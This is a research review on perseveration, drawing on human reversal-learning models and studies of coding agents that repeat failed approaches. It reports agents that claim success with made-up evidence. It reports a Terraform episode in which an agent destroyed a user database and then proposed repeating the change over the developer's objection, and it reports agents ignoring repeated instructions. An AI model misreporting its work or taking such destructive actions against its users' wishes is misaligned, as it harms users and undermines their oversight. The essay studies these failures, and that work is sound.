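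Kanen and colleagues compared seven versions of the model. The three that included stickiness to a picture predicted the choices better than the four that did not, after allowing for the extra complexity. A version with stickiness and a single learning rate for successes and failures did better than one with separate learning rates and no stickiness. The best version had separate learning rates and two kinds of stickiness, to the picture and to the side of the screen. *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports a similar best version, with two learning rates and stickiness to the picture.

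On a placebo, the stimulant users had higher stickiness than the healthy volunteers but also learned more from failures, which is the profile of the habitual repeater. The people with OCD also learned more from failures than the volunteers, but had lower stickiness. When Kanen and colleagues simulated participants from the fitted values, the simulated stimulant users made the most perseverative errors and the simulated OCD group made the fewest. When they set stickiness to the same value for everyone, the groups no longer differed.

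This is good evidence that stickiness can produce the group difference, but weaker evidence that it explains differences between individuals. Among the real participants on placebo, stickiness correlated with perseverative errors only in the healthy group. This may be partly because the two measures cover different trials. *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* explains that stickiness reflects repetition throughout the task, whereas the usual perseveration scores cover only the trials after a reversal.

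A high perseveration score can also come from learning quickly from rewards. In *Effect of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) on reinforcement learning in humans*, people on LSD who had learned faster from rewards before the reversal made more perseverative errors after it. Stickiness did not correlate significantly with those errors. In the model, faster learning from rewards may have given the old option a higher value, which then had to drop further before people switched.

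### Fitting it to language models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose which of two planets to search for gold, 100 times per game, answering with a single letter each time. When each planet paid out 25% of the time and the models ran on the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini changed planets after only 3% of their failures and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The researchers conclude that the models learn slowly, based on fitted learning rates between 0.09 and 0.22, and choose almost deterministically, based on a fitted $\beta$ of almost 5, the highest value allowed.

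Their version of the model has no $\kappa$, so a habit of repeating could show up as weak learning instead, much as in the worked example. They acknowledge that adding perseveration might change how to interpret the very high $\beta$. Calling the behaviour rigid in this condition is also a problem, because both planets stayed equally good and leaving one gained nothing on average.

Studies that include stickiness have mixed results. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), models that answered without reasoning were less sticky than people in a game with two options. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek became stickier but another model did not, and a game with four options produced no consistent pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a short program to describe Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in a repeated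 game. The program has separate learning rates for wins and losses and a bonus for repeating the last choice. This gives some reason to keep both the separate learning rates and the stickiness term when fitting a language model's choices.

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that a language model, like people, learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from those that were worse. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) treats this bias and plain perseveration as two separate sources of repeated choices. A model that includes only learning rates for the two kinds of outcome can therefore mislead, because it cannot separate the bias from perseveration.

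A good fit also doesn't show that a model can change its choices after a reversal. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows that a formula that only repeats the last choice, with some fixed probability, predicts people's choices in a reversal task reasonably well. People repeat themselves most of the time, so the formula is usually right, even though it can't learn that the options have swapped. A stricter check, used by Kanen and colleagues, is to let the fitted model play the game and see whether it switches after a reversal. Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

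Coding agents are also harder to score than people in a reversal task, who make hundreds of choices between the same two pictures. A coding run may contain five failures, each with a different message, and the agent has no fixed list of options. Researchers would have to pool many runs of one model on tasks with known strategies, and someone would still have to decide what counts as one strategy.

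### Requirements for a good test

A test of perseveration has to offer an alternative that works and that the agent could reasonably find. Otherwise a repeat may only show that the agent had no better option. *SciAgentGym* keeps only tasks with at least one verified solution, but this doesn't guarantee a way around every individual error. Offering more than one alternative also helps, because in a task with two options, someone who won't leave the old one and someone who avoids the other because it used to fail make identical choices. *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* describes a task that adds a third, neutral picture. After the reversal, a person who is stuck keeps choosing the old picture, while a person who is avoiding the formerly bad picture chooses the neutral one. A coding test could do the same by offering both an approach that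 failed early in the run but works later and one that the agent hasn't tried.

The feedback should make clear that the strategy has failed and will keep failing. In Kanen and colleagues' task, participants were right to ignore an occasional frown, so a single repeat after a failure was little evidence of perseveration. An error message that could equally come from a typo, a broken tool or an overloaded server is similarly ambiguous. Such messages are common in real programming, but a test that uses them needs another way to establish when a competent programmer would have abandoned the strategy.

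Some runs should contain no change, like the control branches of the calendar test. Without them, an agent that abandons its strategy after a change seems to have responded to the feedback, when it might have abandoned the strategy anyway. These runs also help detect stickiness, because a habit of repeating should appear whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Finally, the score must penalize an agent for switching without need. All four *SciAgentGym* rates are measured only after a failure, so they don't count cases where an agent abandons a strategy that works. An agent that picked one of ten tools at random at every step would score at least 90% on both adaptation and loop escape. The calendar test's set-shifting accuracy does penalize calls to other groups, but it combines them with missed changes in one number. Separate rates are more informative, because an agent that makes fewer errors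 of one kind may make more of the other. In all three of Kanen and colleagues' groups, the people who learned fastest from failures were also the most likely to switch away from the correct picture after a misleading frown.

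## How often failed coding runs repeat the same approach

In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and classified what each agent did after it could no longer succeed. In 15% of the runs, the agent mostly kept repeating one approach. This is a fairly direct count of perseveration, but it depends on how the researchers decided that a run could no longer succeed, and on whether sticking to a wrong diagnosis counts as repeating an approach.

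The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. Tests check only the final state of the machine. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked in three harnesses. Zhao and colleagues kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations of model and harness had attempted, which gave 1,794 usable runs, about a third successful. They left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally. An agent that gets stuck may well loop until its time is up, so the true share of repetition could be higher than 15%.

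### Three marks on a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- The decisive error, $t_{\text{err}}$, is the mistake that eventually made the run fail. It need not be the first mistake.
- Lock-in, $t_{\text{lock}}$, is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign, $t_{\text{obs}}$, is the first output that reveals a problem, if there is one.

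The difference $t_{\text{lock}} - t_{\text{err}}$ is the number of steps the agent has to fix its error. An agent that makes its decisive error at step 4 and locks in at step 7 has three steps to fix it.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Within a single run, the agent usually had less time to fix the error before lock-in than these figures suggest. The median was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten.

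Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for each. Two people then read the whole run independently, corrected the draft and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before the discussion was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement may have come from trusting Claude's draft, since both people started from it.

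### What agents did after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues call all steps after lock-in wasted. They gave each failed run one label, for the behaviour that took up most of those steps:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that can no longer help | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
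| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repetition is less common than wrong repairs but wastes more steps per run. Runs in which the agent mainly repeated itself wasted about 1.9 times as many steps as the average failed run (29% divided by 15%), compared with 1.6 times for wrong repairs. Yet the median repeating run had fewer steps left, 17 against 21, so some repeating runs must have gone on for a very long time.

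The 15% leaves out some runs that contain repetition. For example, an agent that repeated a command six times and then spent ten steps on pointless checks would be counted under checks. Some repeating agents may also have had no negative feedback to ignore, because 28% of the failed runs never produced an error signal. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error appeared 17 steps after lock-in.

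### Responding to an error in time

Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but the agent reacted to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. (The last two percentages must refer only to runs that had a signal, since only 74% of successful runs had one.) Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

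The gap is large, but the comparison favours the successful runs. They never lock in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in. The median lock-in is at about step 12, while the median first visible sign is at about step 16, so many agents in the 63% that did not respond in time may have seen their first sign only after lock-in. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of steps after the first sign.

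In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within 5 steps. Failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair, but if hard problems simply take longer to fix, a limit could cut off repairs that would have worked.

The length of a whole run is a similarly poor sign that an agent is stuck. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Earlier studies had linked long runs to failure, but among runs on the same task, the successful ones tended to be longer. This doesn't prove that extra steps help, because stronger agents may also work longer. On one task that needed a one-line fix, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and one using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent reproduced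 the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. The GPT-4 agent found the right file but edited it repeatedly, causing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

### A missing program taken for a missing permission

Zhao and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent, Gemini, seems flexible at first. It had to set up a shared folder at `/srv/shared` for a user group called `research`.

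1. It ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`. Here `mkdir` creates a folder, and `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights. The error was "sudo: not found".
2. It concluded that it had no administrator rights and ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, to create the folder and then the group. Same error.
3. It concluded that it was not allowed to create `/srv/shared` and tried a folder under `/tmp` instead, again with `sudo` for the group and users. Same error.
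4. It wrote that it would now create the group and users without `sudo`, but the command printed in the paper is identical to the one before. Same error.

It then created the folder inside its own home folder, set the access rules and checked them. The rules were in place, but the folder was not where the task required it.

The error meant only that the machine had no program called `sudo`. The final check listed the folder as `/root/srv/shared`, with `root` as its owner, so the agent was evidently already working as the administrator and didn't need `sudo`. In the second step, `&&` made the shell run the second command only if the first succeeded. The `sudo` error therefore implied that `mkdir` had already created `/srv/shared` when the agent decided that it couldn't create the folder.

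Under an exact-match rule, only step 4 of this run would count as a repeat, and even that may be a copying error in the paper. If solutions are distinguished by location, the agent tried three. It believed throughout that it lacked permission, and each new location was a sensible choice given that belief.

### Repetition or a false belief

This run suggests an alternative explanation for much of what looks like perseveration. An agent may respond to every error and still fail because it interprets each one through the same wrong assumption. The 24% of runs with wrong repairs in the table above fit this description, since the agent noticed a problem and kept trying to fix it but had misidentified the cause.

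Zhao and colleagues attribute 31% of the decisive errors to a false premise, meaning an assumption that the agent never checked, and only 4% to an agent that carried on despite evidence against its assumption. Ignoring feedback therefore seldom started a failure, but it was more important later, when the agent had already gone wrong.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by classifying individual mistakes. Annotators marked mistaken steps in runs on programming and terminal tasks, and a language model sorted the 6,967 mistakes into 88 predefined types. One type, "repeated same action", means running a failed action again without meaningful change. It is among the most common of the 14 types of action fault, which together make up 45% of all mistakes. An exact percentage for this type would mean little,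 because two judging models agreed poorly on such fine distinctions (kappa 0.30).

They agreed more on whether a mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one (0.64). Of the action faults, 35% were new, compared with 69% of the reasoning faults. Reasoning and planning faults made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while action faults made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Agents therefore seem to usually start with a bad assumption or plan and then run failed or repeated commands. In terminal tasks, 58% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 5% of steps after a correct one.

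Noticing the mistake didn't help much. Rahman and colleagues had a model read the agent's reasoning after its first mistake and judge whether the agent ever acknowledged it. On programming tasks, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed. On terminal tasks, they solved it 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they had not. Agents may be more likely to notice the mistakes that are hardest to undo, which could hide a benefit. But the result could also mean that agents know something is wrong but not what, or that they know what is wrong and carry on anyway, like Luria's patient in Moscow. The list of mistakes includes a type for recognizing trouble without changing the approach, but the whole family it belongs to accounts for only 4% of all mistakes. The failure Luria described therefore seems rare here, or at least rarely visible in what agents write.

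Whether sticking to a wrong diagnosis counts as perseveration depends on whether the agent must be failing to give up a strategy or just a belief. The working definition concerns strategies, and an agent that keeps treating a missing program as a permission problem does have one strategy, which is to find a place where it has permission. The card test also covers beliefs, since people can perseverate on a guess that was never right. If all the wrong repairs in Zhao and colleagues' table count, perseveration's share of failed runs rises from 15% to 39%, and its share of wasted steps from 29% to 68%. The higher figures are probably overestimates, because some of those agents must have tried several wrong diagnoses.

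A harness that looks for repeated commands can interrupt an agent that runs the same one 17 times, but it would not flag most of the Gemini run. Prompting the Gemini agent to try something else would have been useless because it was already trying new locations. It needed to be told that it was the administrator, or to check by running a command such as `whoami`.

### Labels assigned in hindsight

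The annotators knew how each run had ended, and this affects the labels. Lock-in is the point after which no recovery happened, so every failed run must have one, even if the agent was close to a solution when it ran out of steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the runs "empirically" unrecoverable. Knowing that the repair failed also makes "wrong problem" an easier label to choose. The same three attempts at a diagnosis might look like careful debugging if a fourth had worked.

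The table covers only failed runs, so it cannot show whether repetition is more common in them than in successful runs. Agents in successful runs also made errors, and some presumably repeated an approach several times before it worked or they dropped it.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well an observer can detect lock-in without knowing a run's outcome. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 2,659 opening excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and asked each time whether the run had already locked in. When Claude said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18% of the locked-in runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failed runs before they locked in.

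Lock-in may be impossible to detect at the time, in which case it is unfair to blame the agent for carrying on, or the monitor may have been poor at detecting it. Rahman and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in complete runs, with all the later evidence available, and even the best model found the exact step in fewer than a third of the programming and terminal runs.

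Rahman and colleagues also used a stricter rule for their own labels, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. Under this rule, the median first mistake in failed terminal runs falls at step 7, the same as Zhao and colleagues' decisive error. The match offers some reassurance about when runs go wrong, but it is not independent confirmation because both groups drew heavily on the same public collection of runs. It is also not evidence about lock-in or what agents did afterwards.

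### Newer models and human experts

The overlap also means that the coding runs in both papers come from 2025 models. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, with people. It uses seven past competitions from Kaggle, a website where participants compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given problem. The human data are 430 histories of saved code from participants ranging from beginners to top-ranked experts. GPT-5.4 mini worked for up to twelve hours in one of two harnesses, either Codex, which improves a single solution step by step, or MLEvolve, which grows a tree of solutions and keeps several branches open.

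Yan and colleagues counted an edit as a change of direction if it replaced the underlying model, how the program represents the data, the training goal or the method of checking results. 25% of human edits changed direction, compared with 9% of Codex's and 58% of MLEvolve's. The human changes were followed by more improvements than setbacks over the next three steps, while the gains and losses after MLEvolve's changes cancelled out. Because both harnesses ran the same language model, neither Codex's low rate nor MLEvolve's high rate can be attributed to the model alone.

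Codex's 9% is an unreliable average because the ten runs varied widely in length. In the six longest runs, one of which had more than a thousand edits, only 2–5% of edits changed direction. In two short runs the rate was about 60%, but that was only four or five changes in each. The measure also hides exact repetition, because it merges consecutive versions with identical code. In one Codex run, this reduced 1,290 scored versions to 16.

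Codex often adjusted its ensemble, a set of models whose predictions it combined. In 78% of these edits, it changed how much weight each model got without adding a new model. Among people, adding or replacing a model made an improvement more likely, while changing only the weights made it less likely. For Codex, neither kind of edit affected the likelihood of improvement. This resembles the install run, where the agent varied the details of one strategy. But a score that stops rising is much weaker feedback than an error message, and small adjustments do sometimes win competitions, so it is less clear when Codex should have stopped.

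Top competitors sometimes returned to an approach they had dropped earlier, which would count against them in a simple tally of repetition. They did this in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex did it once in 658 opportunities and MLEvolve never in 344. MLEvolve's zero may be misleading, since Yan and colleagues followed each branch of its tree separately, and a jump back to an older branch would not show up as a return. Codex recovered from 89% of its drops in score by continuing to adjust its current solution, while the top competitors recovered from 79% of theirs.

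A planning prompt, which the harness repeated every 30 minutes, instructed Codex to avoid repeated small adjustments and to check regularly whether it had settled into one kind of work. Changes to the weights alone fell roughly fivefold, and scores improved in five of the seven competitions. Repeating a reminder without the planning advice did not help. The prompt also overcorrected by banning a simple way of checking results. Codex stopped using it altogether, although top competitors still used it about a quarter of the time.

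These comparisons are uneven because people worked on the competitions for weeks and made only some of their work public, while the agents had half a day. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, so the strongest models may behave differently.

### When a developer rejects an approach

In everyday use, negative feedback often comes from the developer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions from public code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's actions, then discarded those without clear evidence in the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

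In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 12% it had misdiagnosed the technical problem. In one misdiagnosis, a developer pasted errors that named files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings, but the next build produced errors in the same files.

Tang and colleagues do not count how often an agent returned to an approach the developer had rejected. The nearest category is loss of context, where the agent contradicts something settled earlier in the conversation, for example by going back to an old page design. It accounts for 4% of the causes. Some returns will fall under broken instructions instead, since agents sometimes ignored a request even after the developer repeated it several times. Neither category's share measures the rate of perseveration, because both include first-time mistakes.

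In one episode, an agent did return to a failed approach. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent edited the settings for Terraform, a tool that builds and changes cloud services from text files, and the change replaced the database of user accounts, destroying the existing data. The developer objected furiously, but the agent's next set of changes would have deleted the accounts again. The developer noticed this from an error message, and only afterward did the agent write, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." The developer told it to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

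To measure how often agents return to a rejected approach, researchers would have to check what the agent proposed after each rejection, including the cases where it complied. Tang and colleagues' collection of complaints omits those cases. It also misses developers who silently undo the agent's work or fix the code themselves, so even a careful count of repeated rejections in these conversations would probably be too low.

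## Failed attempts in the context and a Claude Code bug that erased reasoning

Several experiments have found that a failed attempt in the context makes a model more likely to fail in the same way again. This is a reason for harnesses not to keep all of the history, but deleting history may also lead to repetition. In spring 2026 a bug in Claude Code deleted part of the agent's context, and users complained that the agent repeated itself.

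### What the bug deleted

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the context along with the commands and their results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains how a change on 26 March interfered with this. To make resuming a session faster and cheaper, the harness was supposed to delete the older reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour, then go back to keeping everything.

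Because of the bug, the harness deleted older reasoning again on every later turn, so only the most recent block stayed in the model's context. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost the reasoning behind the work in progress. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, making them seem "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

The bug deleted only the agent's reasoning. The user's messages, the agent's commands and the error messages stayed, so the agent could see what it had done but not why. Suppose that in the install run, the agent reads the pg_config error, concludes that every version of psycopg2 will fail to compile on this machine, and rules out older versions without trying them. That conclusion is recorded only in its reasoning. Once the reasoning is deleted, the agent may try an older version unless it reaches the same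 conclusion again from the error message.

This explanation is plausible, but the incident is weak evidence for it. Anthropic gives no count of repeated commands and no comparison with unaffected sessions. Users may have called the agent repetitive because it reread files or explained things twice, not because it retried a failed approach. For 12 of the 15 days, Claude Code also had a lower default reasoning effort, and users complained about that too. All the affected sessions had been idle for over an hour, so they may have been unusually long or difficult.

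### Planned deletions of reasoning

Researchers who deleted reasoning on purpose got mixed results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, found that keeping the reasoning from earlier turns consistently improved agents' results, with particularly large gains in software engineering. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) found the opposite on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks. An agent that kept all its reasoning solved 12.4% of the tasks, while one that kept only the current step's reasoning solved 15.8%. The agent with full reasoning also averaged 26 steps per run, compared with 16 for the other.

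The difference may come from the models. MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in the context, so deleting that reasoning gives the model input it wasn't designed for. An agent that solves one task in eight may also have little earlier reasoning worth keeping.

Claude Code always kept the latest block of reasoning, except when a user interrupted. In an office task from *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), keeping only the latest block gave the same score as keeping everything (0.87), while deleting all reasoning lowered it to 0.67. In another test, where the agent had already saved its code to disk, deleting its reasoning left the score unchanged, but the model reasoned 2.5 times as much afterwards, presumably to reconstruct what it had lost. These tests are narrow, and saved code doesn't usually record which approaches the agent rejected.

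New reasoning can replace much of the old, at least in short tasks. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether agents track a state that changes during a task. When the agents reasoned before each action, keeping their earlier reasoning made little difference, though in longer episodes of 16 turns, keeping it reduced violations by 2.8 percentage points.

Only one of these comparisons measured repetition. In four conversation tasks from *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), a model reused fewer phrases from its earlier reasoning when that reasoning was still in the context, but it also did worse on three of the tasks. The reduced repetition fits the complaints about Claude Code, although the comparison measured repeated phrases rather than repeated strategies.

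### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simple task to study the effect of visible errors. The model gets a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word and has to add the matching number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

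The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Even larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, got worse as the share of errors rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

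Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The harness had removed their reasoning from previous turns, so they may have started each sum from scratch. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, which would be the opposite of the concern that single-turn training causes repetition. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

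Self-conditioning is not perseveration under the working definition, because nobody told the models that their answers were wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, came closer to studying perseveration by testing whether a warning helps. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

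The strongest models lost little accuracy. On problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, one wrong solution in the context lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91% to 85% and left Gemini 3 Pro's at 99%. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 59% to 21%. When that model repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate with more answers.

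Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the new solutions resembled the wrong ones. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong one were closer to it than solutions they wrote without seeing it. The agent in the install run similarly changed the details of a failed strategy but kept its structure.

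Labelling the solution as wrong and warning the models not to copy it did not remove the effect. When they had found the error themselves, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes scored higher than they had without a wrong solution, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. Its accuracy with a wrong solution in view rose from 18% to 41% on one competition and from 19% to 21% on another. The training also made it worse at using correct solutions, which it now sometimes abandoned.

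### Contextual inertia and the single-turn anchor

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones when a user adds or corrects information over several messages. It defines contextual inertia as a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning when new instructions arrive, even if they make part of it wrong. In the tests with corrections, a maths problem starts with wrong numbers, and the user corrects them one message at a time.

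To measure inertia, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely the final answer's reasoning resembled the previous answer's. It rated most pairs as strongly similar, and the ratings were about the same whether the conversation ended in a correct or an incorrect answer. They conclude that the models carry over both good and bad reasoning. But similar reasoning is not in itself a fault, because correcting a number in a maths problem usually leaves the method unchanged.

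GPT-4o also classified the causes of wrong final answers, attributing 70–90% to wrong or misleading earlier responses and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The 70–90% share is probably higher because the researchers used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it got all the information at once, which excluded many problems that were too hard for it.

Their remedy is reinforcement learning with a two-part reward for the final answer:

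$$R = R_v + \alpha R_s$$

$R_v$ is an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0. $R_s$ is the single-turn anchor reward. It measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same answer after reading a single message with all the correct information and none of the earlier attempts:

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. The root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the reward is its cube root, 0.71. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of answers the model samples per conversation. With eight samples, the anchor would add 0.09, so a wrong answer could never score higher than a correct one.

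Training uses only conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the single message. The anchor therefore pulls the model towards what it would have written with a clean start. These are the accuracies on the maths problems with corrections:

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
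| Qwen3-4B | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. The anchor never added more than two points, and it made one model slightly worse. The anchor helped more when users added information without correcting anything. On coding problems of that kind, Qwen3-4B went from 37% to 47% with the outcome reward alone and to 55% with both, although all the training problems were in maths.

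After training, the models' answers stayed close to their earlier ones when a conversation had been going well and moved away from them when it had been going badly, so the models had not simply learned to ignore the history.

The method would be harder to use for coding agents. In these conversations the user supplies all the information, so the researchers can easily combine it into one message, but a coding agent learns much of what it needs by trying things. For the install run, someone would have to rewrite the request to mention the missing pg_config.

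### Test output from an older version

An accurate record of a failure can also mislead an agent if the code has changed since. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, gave two Qwen2.5 models correct solutions to 27 short Python tasks and asked for a revision. The models were free to return the program unchanged. In one condition, the prompt included test failures from an earlier, wrong version and presented them as results for the current program. With five attempts per task, each condition had 135 attempts:

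| Text supplied with the correct program | Programs the 7B model broke | Programs the 14B model broke |
|---|---|---|
| Current test output | 5 | 4 |
| Outdated test output | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| A note that no result was available | 0 | 10 |

The 14B model broke 25% of the programs when given outdated output and 3% when given current output, a significant difference (p = 0.034). It also broke 13% when given only neutral text, so part of the harm comes from asking for a revision when nothing needs fixing. The difference between outdated output and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, nor were any of the 7B model's differences.

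One task needed a cipher that shifts letters by 4 places, and the earlier version had shifted them by 12. With the old failure report in its prompt, the 7B model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The fault lies in the prompt, which gave no sign that the report was out of date, though in a log the change would look like a return to a strategy that had already failed. In an ordinary coding session, the order of the messages usually shows that a test result came before an edit, which should make this mistake less likely.

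Gao and colleagues propose that the harness attach a fingerprint of the code to every test result and reject results from any other version. When they replayed the recorded attempts, this check caught all 12 and all 34 cases of damage from outdated output. They also ran a live trial with the 7B model and a stricter harness that also rejected changes that failed further tests. With this harness, the model broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without it, though the difference was not significant. It also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 of 135 instead of 100.

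### Deleting the attempt but keeping the reason

The complaints about Claude Code and the experiments with visible errors would be consistent if an agent needs to know that an approach failed, and why, but doesn't need the full attempt in its context. Deleting everything would then be a mistake, although Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before a retry. In Yang's model, an attempt has $T$ steps and fails if any step has an error, so it succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, where the per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ is higher when a failed attempt is in the context.

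Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, notes that in Yang's fit to results on SWE-bench Verified, the error rate is 7.1 times as high after a failure. For an attempt with ten steps and a 2% chance of error at each step, that would reduce the chance of success from 82% to 22%. But only failed tasks are retried, and those tend to be harder, which could explain part of the increase in errors.

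Gumaan tested clearing the context directly, using very small models. Recording a failed tool call and its error message raised the probability of the same call from 6% to 54%, among four candidate calls. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the models were mainly copying the text of the call. A model with half a billion parameters then attempted 24 office tasks with different records of its failures:

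| What the context kept | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Nothing | 80% | 33% |
| A short description of the failure, without the call | 16% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, because the model always chose the most probable next token and so produced the same call from the same context. Sampling tokens at random would produce more varied calls. The short description halved the repetition rate, but with only 24 tasks this could be chance, and the model did not solve more tasks.

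*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) made a similar comparison with 13 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a failure, the harness added a note with the failed call, the error and advice on what to do next. One version kept the original exchange in the context, and another replaced it with the note. On invented tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, excluding two Llama models.

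They also tested one smaller and one larger Qwen model on failures inserted into real coding sessions. The smaller model chose a correct next action 56% of the time when the original exchange stayed and 51% when the note replaced it, not a clear difference. For the larger model, the figures were 58% and 46%. Without any note, both models were correct less than a quarter of the time. The content of the record mattered more than whether the original exchange was still there. This is the best support for the idea among these studies, but the note also told the models what to do, so the gain can't be credited to the reason alone.

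Replacing the exchange with a note made one of the Llama models, Llama-3.3-70B, much less likely to stop when it should. It correctly stopped after 95% of unfixable errors with no note, 2% when the note replaced the exchange, and 100% when the note followed the exchange. The note's position also differed between the versions, and further tests suggest that this caused much of the drop.

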